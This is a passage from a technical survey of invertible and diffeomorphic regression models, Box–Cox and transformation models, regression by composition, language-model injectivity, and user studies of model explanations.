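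A second version of the objective measures how much the answer changes with the discarded internal coordinates. Doubling all the internal coordinates halves these slopes and cuts the objective to a quarter, although the features still contain the same information. Training could therefore keep lowering the objective just by scaling up the coordinates. Verdière and colleagues propose a penalty that draws the internal coordinates towards a standard normal distribution, which amounts to adding a normalising-flow objective to the regression.

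They also append random numbers to the input to make the features more flexible, and average the prediction over many draws. This makes the model harder to interpret. In a model with one feature, each input then covers a range of the plotted curve instead of a single point, and its prediction is the average over that range.

A table of measured concrete strengths, unlike a simulation, has no gradients, so the method would need another way to estimate them.

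#### A matrix between two invertible networks

Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, place a matrix A between two invertible networks and call the result a Linearizer:

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)).

The function f is nonlinear in the usual sense, but it is linear under a new definition of addition. To add two inputs under this definition, we apply g_x to both, add the results and apply the inverse of g_x. Suppose g_x is the stage from the running example and we add (1, 2) to itself. The stage maps (1, 2) to (5, 2), the sum is (10, 4), and the inverse maps that to (10 − 16, 4) = (−6, 4). Ordinary addition would give (2, 4), so an analyst who hears that the model is linear can't use everyday intuitions about sums.

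The new definition makes calculations easier. Berman and colleagues trained an image generator that normally takes many small steps. Because every step is a matrix in the same internal space, they could multiply 100 of them together in advance and generate an image in one step. On photographs of faces, the one-step images scored 131 on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 127 for the full 100 steps (lower is better). They present this as a demonstration and acknowledge that the quality is far from the best available.

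It would be natural to interpret the matrix through its singular values, which in an ordinary linear model show how strongly each direction affects the output. But the networks on either side can absorb any rescaling. Suppose that A multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second alone, so its singular values are 4 and 1. Now double the first output of g_x and halve the first output of g_y. The function stays the same if the new matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 4 / (2 × 2) = 1:

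| Step | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first network | (3, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Singular values of the matrix | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| After the matrix | (12, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Undoing the rescaling of g_y | nothing to undo | (12, 2) |
| Final output | g_y⁻¹(12, 2) | g_y⁻¹(12, 2) |

Other scales would give singular values of 100 and 1 for the same function. Berman and colleagues point out that the networks can reduce the matrix to zeros and ones, so only its rank, the number of independent directions it preserves, gives information about the function. In a regression with a single output, the rank is 1 unless the model always predicts the same number.

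The matrix is more informative when both networks must be the same, as in the image generator. Any change on one side of the matrix must then be undone on the other, which preserves its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches the directions it doesn't turn). A matrix can also be informative when it belongs to a family that shares the same networks. Berman and colleagues use one pair of networks for several painting styles, with a separate matrix for each style, and blend two styles by averaging their matrices.

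In *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026) build networks that have fewer outputs than inputs and a built-in pseudo-inverse, which returns one input that produces the requested output exactly. Many inputs can produce the same output, so the method adds extra coordinates that make the network invertible, then picks the candidate whose full set of coordinates is closest to zero. Ehrlich and colleagues note that many choices of extra coordinates are valid and that each leads to its own pseudo-inverse.

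In the running example, with x2 as the extra coordinate, the inverse returns the input (5, 0) for an output of 5. With x2 − 0.5 × (x1 + x2²) as the extra coordinate, it returns (−1.25, 2.5). Both inputs give 5, and the choice between them is as arbitrary as in the one-step recipe for counterfactuals.

#### Local rotations

Gonoskov builds Twincher from small rotations. Each one turns two coordinates around a learned centre, by an angle that gets smaller as the distance from the centre grows. Rotating a point doesn't change its distance from the centre, so the inverse can calculate the same angle and turn the point back. The full sequence of rotations is therefore exactly invertible, and it also preserves volume. As with the radial layers of Gerdes and Cheng, a long sequence is hard to picture even though each step is easy to picture on its own.

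Twincher is meant to help a numerical solver find an object's position and orientation (its pose) in a depth image. The solver repeatedly adjusts its estimate and compares a computer rendering with the image. If it compares them directly, it can get stuck at a wrong answer, which happened for up to half of the views in one test. Twincher supplies coordinates in which the solver is less likely to get stuck. The network only has to get the general shape of the problem right, because the exact renderer provides the precision. The solver reached a pose that agreed with the sensor data in 80% of 239 real examples.

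This division of labour lets the user check a pose without understanding the network, by testing whether the pose reproduces the depth image. A regression on measured data usually has no exact simulator for such a test.

Twincher's network is invertible, but its solver uses only a few of the network's output coordinates, one for each unknown in the pose. The architecture doesn't guarantee that different poses have different values of these coordinates, so Gonoskov trains the network to achieve this and tests separately for folds, where different poses share the same values.

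### Language models that don't lose their inputs

Large language models have no invertible layers by design, but a recent proof shows that they almost never confuse two inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, study transformers, the usual architecture for language models. They look at the list of numbers that represents the last token, a word or piece of a word, after the model has read a prompt. A map is injective if different inputs always have different outputs, and they prove that this map from prompts is injective with probability one. The proof has three steps:

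1. Fix two different prompts. The squared distance between their internal representations is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. For some choice of weights, the two representations differ, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore separate the prompts with probability one.
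3. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can't squeeze a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none, except in cases that themselves have probability zero. Training therefore preserves the result.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length. Someone could still construct a collision deliberately, for example by giving two words the same starting representation.

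Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They ran 100,000 prompts through six models, compared about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no distance below 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest representations and appended every possible token to each. None of the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model collided.

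They then recovered prompts from a model's internal states with an algorithm that tries possible tokens at each position until the calculated state matches the observed one. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts without error, taking an average of 28 seconds each. It needs the model's weights and the internal states at every position, not just the last one.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows how much harder the task is with only the last state. Badger froze a trained transformer and trained a second network to rebuild passages of up to 512 tokens from that state. The second network identified 5.0% of the tokens correctly, compared with 4.7% when the first transformer was untrained and 33.5% when it had learned to reproduce its input.

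These results don't contradict the proof. Badger notes that the inputs in a finite set are almost guaranteed to have distinct outputs in practice, but that this doesn't mean the inputs can be recovered from those outputs with reasonable effort.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when an analyst fails to find some fact about the prompt in the last state, the information is still there. This also means that companies that store internal states are in effect storing their users' text. But the proof covers an untrained model with random weights, which has learned nothing, so injectivity doesn't show what a trained model does with a prompt.

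The inverse is also defined at fewer positions than the inverse of a diffeomorphism would be. There are finitely many prompts but a continuum of internal positions, so almost every position corresponds to no prompt. An analyst therefore can't move a point to a new position and expect to find a prompt that leads there.

The proof weakens the argument for smooth invertible regression that ordinary networks mix up different inputs between layers. With probability one, an ordinary layer with random weights and a smooth, steadily increasing activation function also maps any finite set of distinct inputs to distinct values. Keeping the 1,030 samples in the Concrete data apart therefore doesn't require an invertible model. Diffeomorphic regression adds an inverse for every internal position and a limit on how close together two inputs can come.

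### The families side by side

| Family | Purpose | What is exact | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffeomorphic regression | Predict a number after a smooth deformation | The split of each prediction into a linear part and a correction | The reason for the deformation and the meaning of the internal coordinates |
| Normalising flows | Calculate densities and generate data | The model's density in the chosen coordinates | The scale and shift networks |
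| Invertible design networks | Propose designs with a desired performance | The network's inverse | Why a design performs well |
| Invertible classifiers | Study what a classifier keeps and ignores | Pairs of different images with identical class scores | How the blocks compute those scores |
| Concept translators | Name parts of another model's representation | The round trip to the concepts and back | The residual factor and how the model combines the concepts |
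| Poincaré feature learning | Replace many inputs with a few features | The inverse of the full map, before it drops coordinates | How each feature depends on the inputs |
| Linearizer | Apply matrix methods to a nonlinear function | Linearity under the new addition, and the rank | Both networks and the size of the singular values |
| Surjective pseudo-invertible networks | Find an input for a given output | The returned input gives that output | Why the method returns that input and not another |
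| Twincher | Help a solver reach the right answer | The inverse of every rotation | The combined effect of many rotations |
| Transformer language models | Predict text | Different prompts have different internal states, with probability one | What the model does with the information |

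## Transforming the response instead of the inputs

The models compared so far apply smooth invertible maps to the inputs or to an internal representation of them, changing many coordinates at once. Statisticians have long applied such maps to the response instead, the number that the regression predicts. A smooth invertible map of a single number is a curve that always rises or always falls, so it is easy to plot. A linear formula combines the untransformed inputs.

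### The Box–Cox transformation

Box and Cox (1964), in *An Analysis of Transformations*, proposed a family of such curves for positive responses. One number, λ, selects the curve:

transformed y = (y^λ − 1)/λ if λ is not zero, and log y if λ is zero.

Apart from shifts and rescaling, λ = 1 leaves the response unchanged, λ = 1/2 takes its square root and λ = −1 takes its reciprocal. The logarithm is used at λ = 0 because the first formula approaches it as λ approaches 0. The model assumes that the transformed response equals a linear formula plus normally distributed noise with the same spread everywhere. Only the logarithm maps the positive numbers onto the whole real line. For any other λ, the transformed values are bounded on one side by −1/λ, so the noise can only be approximately normal.

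The logarithm also gives the easiest coefficients to read. Suppose that

log strength = 3 + 0.1x + noise,

where the noise has a median of zero. The logarithm is increasing, so undoing it takes medians to medians, and the median strength is exp(3 + 0.1x). Raising x by one changes this to exp(3 + 0.1x + 0.1), which is exp(0.1) = 1.105 times as large. A median of 20 megapascals becomes 22.1, and a median of 60 becomes 66.3. The coefficient therefore means "10.5% more" whatever the starting point. With λ = 1/2, the same coefficient would raise the square root of the median by 0.05, which takes a median of 4 to 4.20 and a median of 100 to 101.0.

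Exponentiating the mean of the log strength doesn't give the mean strength. If the noise on the log scale is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives the median, and the mean is 13% higher. Box and Cox point out that totals, such as a factory's yield over many batches, depend on the mean, so an analyst who needs a total has to account for this difference when converting the results back.

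One of their examples concerns how many loading cycles worsted yarn survived in 27 tests with different yarn lengths, stretching amplitudes and loads. The original experimenters had fitted an equation with squares and products of the inputs, ten coefficients in all, and the conclusions were "very complicated and messy". After taking logarithms of the response and the inputs, Box and Cox could round the result to

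cycles to failure = constant × (amplitude / length)^−5 × load^−3.

Raising the load from 40 to 50 grams multiplies the yarn's life by (50/40)^−3, or about 0.51. The data strongly supported the logarithm, which corresponds to λ = 0, since the best λ was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.06.

In another example, 48 animals each received one of three poisons and one of four treatments. The best λ for their survival times was −0.75, but Box and Cox chose −1, which was well inside the confidence interval, because the reciprocal of a survival time can be read as a rate of dying. On the original scale, the effect of a treatment seemed to depend on the poison. On the reciprocal scale, that interaction shrank to about the size of the noise, so adding the two effects was enough to describe how the factors combine, as compositional coverage requires.

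### Coefficients on an estimated scale

In both examples, the same data were used to help choose the scale and to estimate the coefficients. Box and Cox calculated that estimating λ used only one degree of freedom, about the same as fitting one more coefficient. Bickel and Doksum disputed this in 1981. They treated the coefficients as quantities on an unknown true scale and showed that the estimates can vary much more when λ is also estimated. A small change in λ stretches or shrinks the transformed response, which changes all the coefficients.

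Carroll and Ruppert (1981), in *On prediction and the power transformation family*, give an example of a regression on one input where the logarithm is the correct transformation. In this example, estimating λ instead of knowing it multiplies the variance of the slope by almost 8 and the variance of the intercept by about 50.

Box and Cox called this result obvious and "scientifically irrelevant" in *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited, Rebutted* (1981, published 1982). Their example has two groups, with responses near 995 in one and near 1005 in the other. The difference is 10 units on the original scale and about 0.00001 on the reciprocal scale. Every power transformation is almost a straight line between 995 and 1005, so the data give no basis for choosing between the two scales. Without a stated scale, the difference "could be virtually anything", even though the data determine it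 precisely on any particular scale.

They also argued that most of the instability disappears if the analyst divides the transformed response by the geometric mean of the data raised to the power λ − 1. In the example, the geometric mean is about 1,000, so the reciprocal difference becomes 0.00001 × 1,000², which is 10 again. This scaling is the one-dimensional version of the determinant correction in normalising flows. Box and Cox had used it in 1964 to estimate λ, because without it a transformation could seem to fit better just by making all the numbers smaller.

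In *The analysis of transformed data* (1984), Hinkley and Runger sided with Box and Cox, appealing to common sense and to the meaning of the parameters. Carroll and Ruppert's *Power Transformations When Fitting Theoretical Models to Data* describes an earlier version of the argument, which holds that a coefficient means nothing without its scale, so the relevant uncertainty is what remains once the analyst has chosen λ. In large samples, this uncertainty is the same as if λ had been known from the start, so no adjustment is needed. Hinkley and Runger nevertheless found the version of the transformation that divides by the geometric mean unsatisfactory in several respects. Carroll objected to their argument because conditioning on the estimated λ causes difficulties for hypothesis tests in unbalanced designs, such as comparisons of groups of different sizes.

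Both sides accepted Bickel and Doksum's mathematics but disagreed about whether anyone should want a coefficient on an unknown scale. Later practice has followed Box and Cox. Atkinson, Riani and Corbellini (2021), in *The Box-Cox Transformation*, recommend estimating λ and then choosing a plausible nearby value with a physical interpretation. With a lot of data, there may be no such value. For 509 observations of loyalty card use, λ = 1/3 was rejected once outliers were removed, while 0.4 was accepted, a power of spending that few people can interpret intuitively.

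Predictions avoid this problem because they are converted back to the original unit. Carroll and Ruppert found that estimating λ adds little error to the predicted median. When the noise is small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the mean squared error rises by a fraction 1/p, where p is the number of coefficients, so it rises by 25% in a model with four coefficients. The data can determine the predictions well while leaving the internal scale almost undetermined, as with the stages of a diffeomorphic regression.

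Another remedy is to decide on the formula for the response first and let the transformation deal only with the noise. Carroll and Ruppert apply the same curve to both sides:

transformed y = transformed f(x) + noise.

The formula f(x) is then the median response for every λ, and its parameters keep their units. Atkinson and colleagues use this method on the jaw lengths of 167 foetuses. Jaw length increases linearly with age but also becomes more variable. Taking the logarithm of length alone evens out the variation but makes the relationship with age curved, so the model needs a squared term. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the equation does the same for the variation while keeping the straight line, whose slope is still in millimetres per week.

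### Transformation models

A power curve may be too rigid, and a coefficient can stay readable without it. Farewell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Regression by composition*, cite Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann for transformation models, which describe the whole distribution of the response for given inputs. A common form is

probability that the response is at most y = F(h(y) − b · x).

Here F is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1, h is an increasing function of the response, fitted to the data in training, and b · x is a weighted sum of the inputs. h has to be increasing because the probability that the response is at most 40 can't exceed the probability that it is at most 50.

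In the logistic version, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The odds of exceeding y are the probability of exceeding it divided by the probability of not doing so:

odds = (1 − F) / F = e^(−(h(y) − b · x)) = e^(b · x) / e^(h(y)).

If one input has a coefficient of 0.7 and rises by one, the numerator is multiplied by e^0.7, or about 2.01. The denominator doesn't change, whatever y is, so the odds of exceeding any given threshold roughly double.

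Suppose that the input is 1 for concrete mixes with an additive and 0 for the others:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it without the additive | Odds without | Odds with | Chance with the additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 megapascals | 80% | 4.00 | 8.06 | 89% |
| 40 megapascals | 50% | 1.00 | 2.01 | 67% |
| 50 megapascals | 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% |

An engineer can use the coefficient without knowing h, because h cancels from the comparison. This means h can be a flexible curve with many parameters. Atkinson and colleagues report that when Ramsay allowed any smooth increasing curve for the yarn data, the result was very close to the curve from the power family.

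The data also determine h, unlike the map between two stages of a diffeomorphic regression. When all the inputs are zero, h(y) is the logarithm of the odds of not exceeding y, which one can estimate by counting samples. An analyst can also test the assumption that all thresholds share a common factor by fitting a separate logistic regression for exceeding 30, 40 and 50 megapascals and checking whether the three coefficients agree. If the additive helps weak mixes but not strong ones, the coefficients will differ, and the single coefficient of 0.7 would be misleading.

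### Giving some terms to a neural network

Deep transformation models replace part of the formula with a neural network, usually to handle an image or text. If the data include a microscope image of the cement, the model can use

F(h(y) − 0.7 × additive − n(image)),

where n is a network that turns the image into a single number. For two samples with the same image, n cancels along with h, so the additive still doubles the odds at every threshold. The same is true if the network changes the whole curve h from image to image. If the network also sets the coefficient, there is a different coefficient for each image, and the analyst can no longer state one effect for all samples.

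The division between readable and opaque terms isn't unique if the network also receives the additive as an input. The network can then add 0.5 × additive to its output while the printed coefficient falls by 0.5 to 0.2, leaving every prediction the same. Withholding the additive from the network prevents this only if the image doesn't reveal which samples contain it.

The coefficient also depends on how much of the other variation in strength the network accounts for. For example, two equally common kinds of cement might have an 80% and a 20% chance of exceeding 40 megapascals. An additive that doubles the odds for each kind raises these chances to 89% and 33%. In a model that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, the average chance rises from 50% to 61%, so the odds rise only by a factor of about 1.57. Farewell and colleagues describe this property of odds ratios, which statisticians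 call noncollapsibility. A better network can therefore give the additive a larger coefficient even if the additive works exactly as before.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Parameter-Centric View on Regression*, propose starting from the effect the analyst wants to report. If that is the relative risk, the risk with treatment divided by the risk without, a readable formula can describe how it varies between patients, and a neural network can supply the rest of the model. Yan and colleagues suggest that the network predict the odds product, which is the odds with treatment multiplied by the odds without, because any positive relative risk is compatible with any positive odds product. For example, a relative risk of 2 and an odds product of 1 give an untreated risk of 1/3 and a treated risk of 2/3, whose odds are 1/2 and 2. If the network predicted the untreated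 risk instead, a prediction of 0.6 and a relative risk of 2 would give an impossible treated risk of 1.2.

In a causal variant, each variable in a causal graph has its own transformation model, with the variable's direct causes as inputs. Because each transformation is increasing, the analyst can recover the noise behind an observed value and reuse it in a counterfactual. In the logarithmic model, if a sample has x = 2 and a strength of 50, keeping its noise and setting x to 3 gives 50 × 1.105 = 55.3. This is the true effect only if the graph is correct and the sample's noise would have stayed the same. No data can confirm the second assumption, because nobody can observe one sample under both conditions. Farewell and colleagues avoid assumptions of this kind in their own causal example.

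### Regression by composition

Farewell and colleagues build a model by applying several maps in sequence, so among readable models it is the closest to a chain of diffeomorphisms. The model starts with a fixed distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and changes it through simple actions. If the first action scales it by 12 and the second shifts it by 50, the result has mean 50 and standard deviation 12. The strength of each action depends on the inputs through its own linear formula. For instance, age might determine the scaling and treatment might determine the shift. One coefficient would then describe how the spread grows with age, and another would describe how treatment changes the average.

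Applying an action twice must be the same as applying it once with the combined strength, and some strength must leave everything unchanged. For example, scaling by 2 and then by 3 is the same as scaling by 6, and scaling by 1/6 undoes both. This rule makes every action easy to invert, but general diffeomorphic stages don't follow it. *Regularized Regression by Composition* (2026), a follow-up on fitting such models with penalties, lists normal, logistic and survival regression among the special cases.

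Some actions change a distribution without transforming individual responses. For a yes-or-no outcome, an action can multiply the odds, the risk or the chance of avoiding the event. Multiplying the odds leaves risks of 0 and 1 unchanged, multiplying the risk leaves only 0 unchanged, and multiplying the chance of avoiding the event leaves only a risk of 1 unchanged.

The coefficients in a model of infant growth remain readable through a chain of three or four actions. The median weight at age x is a·x/(x + b) + c, where a is the total gain the child approaches, b is the age at which the child reaches half that gain, and c is the starting weight. Farewell and colleagues fitted the model to 97 children and plotted ten of them. For eight of the ten, the curve was almost identical to an ordinary least-squares fit of the same formula.

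#### The HIV trial

A second example uses 951 participants in a trial that compared two HIV drugs, zidovudine and didanosine, with zidovudine alone. Within two years, 14% of the patients on both drugs and 28% of those on one had a large fall in immune cells, developed AIDS or died. Farewell and colleagues first wrote down how the treatments might work. Let U be the risk for an effectively untreated patient, Z and D the chances that zidovudine and didanosine work, and T the chance that the patient tolerates the combination:

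risk on one drug = (1 − Z) × U

risk on both drugs = (T × (1 − D) × (1 − Z) + 1 − T) × U.

If Z is 0.4, D is 0.5 and T is 0.9, the combination helps, lowering the risk from 0.60U to 0.37U. If T is only 0.3, the risk with the combination is 0.79U, so it does harm because too many patients stop taking it. Studies had suggested that healthier patients were less willing to put up with the side effects, so the model needed to allow the combination to harm low-risk patients and help high-risk ones, which ordinary logistic regression with a single treatment coefficient can't do.

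The fitted model therefore includes treatment in four actions, which multiply the odds, the risk and the chance of avoiding the event, and raise the odds to a power. It has 11 coefficients. The estimated effect changes from harm to benefit at a very low risk, and the benefit is statistically significant only for patients whose risk on one drug is between about 12% and 60%. Over the range of risks in the trial, two logistic regressions gave similar results.

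Farewell and colleagues report the treatment effect as a plot of one risk against the other rather than a table of coefficients. They say such a plot helps most when a treatment has several parameters. Each of the four actions is simple, but a reader can't easily combine their coefficients.

#### Objections from the discussion

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Order Dependence in Regression by Composition*, show that a coefficient's meaning can depend on what comes after it. Suppose that a patient's risk is 0.40, drug A halves the risk, and drug B multiplies the chance of avoiding the event by 0.9:

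| Order | After the first drug's action | After the second | Risk with B alone | Effect of adding A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.46 | × 0.61 |
| B, then A | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.46 | × 0.50 |

In the first order, A's coefficient still means a factor of 0.5, but for patients who take B the risk falls only to 0.61 of its previous value. An analyst has to undo or account for the later action to interpret the earlier one, as with the stages of a diffeomorphic regression. The order can also determine whether certain robust estimation methods are available.

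If one treatment appears in both actions, its total effect differs from both familiar ones. With the same factors, a risk of p becomes 0.1 + 0.45p, which lowers a risk of 0.40 to 0.28 but raises a risk of 0.10 to 0.145. The HIV model needs this flexibility, but it means that no single coefficient describes the treatment. Farewell and colleagues also note that a yes-or-no treatment can have two coefficients only if another input, such as age, varies. Otherwise the data provide just two risks, too few to determine the model.

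Actions that multiply risks can also produce impossible probabilities. Zhao, Dukes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Variation-Independent Regression by Composition*, point out that the coefficients therefore limit one another's values, and that adding actions tightens these limits. They extend the odds product to two successive treatments with three effects of interest, where any combination of positive values gives valid risks. Replacing one of the relative risks with a ratio of the chances of avoiding the event makes some combinations invalid.

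In *Heather Battey’s invited discussion of ‘Regression by composition’ by Farewell et al*, Battey finds the order of the actions natural for successive treatments but not for characteristics such as age and sex, which a patient has all at once. She also asks whether several plausible causal models could fit the same data equally well. If so, a good fit wouldn't show that the chosen sequence of actions describes how the treatment works.

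### Why these maps are easier to read

The yarn formula has two exponents and a constant, and its only map is the logarithm, which has the same meaning in every data set. The flexible curve in a transformation model has no fixed form, but the model combines it with the inputs in a single subtraction, so the curve cancels when an analyst compares two samples. In a diffeomorphic regression, the flow mixes the inputs before the readout adds anything up, so nothing cancels and a reader has to understand the map itself. The HIV model is in between. It has few parameters and familiar actions, but its rule of combination is too complicated to apply at a glance.

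An increasing map also keeps the responses in order, so the stronger of two samples stays stronger on the transformed scale, a positive coefficient always means more strength, and medians and thresholds convert back exactly. A diffeomorphism of nine internal coordinates has no comparable order to preserve.

This readability limits what the model can represent. Whatever h is, the median is constant wherever b · x is constant, which with two inputs means along straight lines. The level sets of the running example, x1 + x2², are parabolas, so no transformation of the response alone can make it linear in x1 and x2. Box and Cox warn that a transformation can remove only certain interactions. Taking logarithms turns the product x1 × x2 into a sum, but it doesn't simplify x1 + x2². An analyst who notices the curve in a plot can add x2² as a third input. The function is then affine, with weights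 of 1 on x1 and x2², and needs no smooth invertible map of the inputs or the response.

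## Testing explanations on people and against readable models

Whether a model is easy to read depends on its readers, and researchers can test it by checking whether an explanation helps people do a task better than they would without it. They can also check whether a readable model would predict nearly as well, in which case nobody needs the explanation.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and distinguishes tests on people from automatic measurements of whether an explanation matches the model. Both are necessary because people can find a false explanation convincing. If, according to an explanation of a concrete model, adding water makes the concrete stronger, an engineer would object but couldn't tell whether the explanation misdescribes the model or correctly describes a bad one.

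### House prices with visible coefficients

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or just its prediction. For ordinary apartments, the two-input and eight-input models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

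The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each presentation and another 250 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction and then estimated the real price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they overpriced both.

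People who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden coefficients. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants. For the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't.

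The later experiments tested possible reasons for this:

| Participants | Change to the design | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | First experiment | Harmful |
| 750 | Prices divided by ten, close to typical US prices | Harmful |
| 1,000 | People estimated each price before they saw the model | No significant effect |
| 800 | Half the participants received a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

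Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst in the first two experiments, both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. The participants were laypeople, so engineers or doctors might do better, and the model was always a linear regression. But the results show that an explanation can help people predict a model's output and still make them worse at noticing its errors, so a test should measure these two abilities separately.

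In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and then to say how the output would differ if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. An ADA prediction for the Concrete data requires 9,270 kernel values, so anyone predicting the model's output would have to rely on a summary or a plot.

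### Newer studies of regression explanations

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, showed 236 people a house-price model's predictions. One group saw no explanation, one saw importance scores for the inputs, one saw single counterfactuals and one saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each input. For the running example, x1 + x2², one such counterfactual is that the prediction would be at least 6 if x1 were between 2 and 3 and x2 between 2 and 2.5.

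Only the interval group estimated the real prices significantly better than the group without explanations. People in the interval group also let the model decide more often, but not when three of the ten facts about a house were hidden. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the study doesn't establish that intervals are better than single counterfactuals.

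In another part of the study, participants had to guess the model's prediction for new houses without seeing an explanation. None of the explanations they had seen earlier made them significantly better at this. The intervals had helped participants use individual predictions, but participants showed no sign of having learned how the model worked.

An analyst could also produce intervals for a diffeomorphic regression. If the model has no dummy dimension, its lowest prediction in a box of input values lies on the surface of the box, so the analyst only has to search there to check the claim.

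*Comparables XAI* (2026) describes explanations based on similar examples, with adjustments for the differences. Participants thought aloud while they predicted house prices, salaries or energy use. Some less technical participants struggled with the factors of a linear regression, while people with a background in real estate found the adjustments familiar. One participant checked only whether each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then accepted the system's price. An ADA correction, a sum of contributions from old samples, could be presented similarly, and people might accept it just as readily without understanding it.

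None of these studies tested a diffeomorphic regression, and Lohr and Younes didn't test their model's explanations on people. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes a method that would suit such a model, in which participants adjust the internal coordinates to try to reproduce a given example. With an invertible regression, an engineer could move sliders for the internal coordinates, see the concrete mix that the inverse produces, and try to match a target mix. Success would show that the engineer had learned what the coordinates do. Because rotating the internal space changes what the sliders do but not the predictions, the test would have to include several equivalent versions of the model.

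### When one weight absorbs the explanation

Mesomorphic networks are described as explainable by design, but they can give false explanations. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a neural network to produce a separate linear model for every case. The network takes the inputs and returns an intercept and one weight per input, and the prediction is the intercept plus the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Kadra and colleagues advertise this as "free lunch explainability".

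*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate predictions don't determine the weights. Suppose the true relationship is y = x1 + 3·x2. At (2, 4), the correct weights, 1 and 3, give 2 + 12 = 14, but weights of 7 and 0 also give 14. Since the network can produce different weights at every point, it can predict perfectly while its weights wrongly indicate that x2 has no effect.

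The original training method makes this worse because it penalises the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 4 for the correct weights but only 3.5 for weights of 0 and 3.5, which also predict 14, so the penalty favours the false explanation.

Hammer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on data generated from y = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2 plus noise, with 2,000 training examples. The table shows the explanation for one test case, where x1 was −0.095 and x2 was −0.333:

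| | True values | Original network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight of x1 | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight of x2 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2.54 | 0.61 | 2.54 |
| Mean squared error on all test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The original network predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, but its weights implied that neither input mattered. The intercept accounted for nearly all of the prediction because both inputs were close to zero at this point, so using them would have required larger weights.

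The repair, called local fidelity regularisation, adds a penalty during training:

1. Take a training example and another one with a similar answer.
2. Choose a random point on the line between them.
3. Predict the answer there using the weights generated for the original example.
4. Run the full network at that point and penalise the squared difference between the two predictions.

In the first example, weights of 7 and 0 predict 14 at (2, 5), where the true answer is 17, so the squared difference is 9. With the correct weights, the difference is zero.

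On a benchmark function with abrupt steps, the repair reduced the error of the generated weights from 3.95 to 0.13. LIME, which fits a local linear model after training, had an error of 3.20. This comparison favours the repair, because the error measures almost the same thing as the new penalty. The repaired network was mostly about as good as the other methods at ranking the inputs by importance.

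Hammer and colleagues also compared predictions on seven classification data sets using AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases. The repair raised the network's average from 0.808 to 0.818, but ordinary logistic regression, which uses one fixed set of coefficients and doesn't have the fault, scored 0.820. CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, scored highest at 0.829.

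A diffeomorphic regression has a similar weakness if someone reads its linear part as a list of effects. In the running example, the linear part is x1, so x2 has a coefficient of zero even though the slope in x2 at (1, 2) is 4. The penalties on the matrices and the deformation affect how much of an effect goes into the linear part, but neither measures whether the coefficients describe the model's behaviour. Comparing predicted and actual outputs at nearby points, as in the repair, would reveal such a mismatch in a finished model.

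### Readable rivals

#### Sparse linear models

Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets some weights to zero. Each remaining weight is the effect of its input. To model a curve, the analyst has to add inputs such as x2² or the logarithm of age. When inputs are strongly correlated, Lasso may keep a different one on another sample, so a weight of zero doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant.

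#### Additive models

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the general form as

prediction = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … ,

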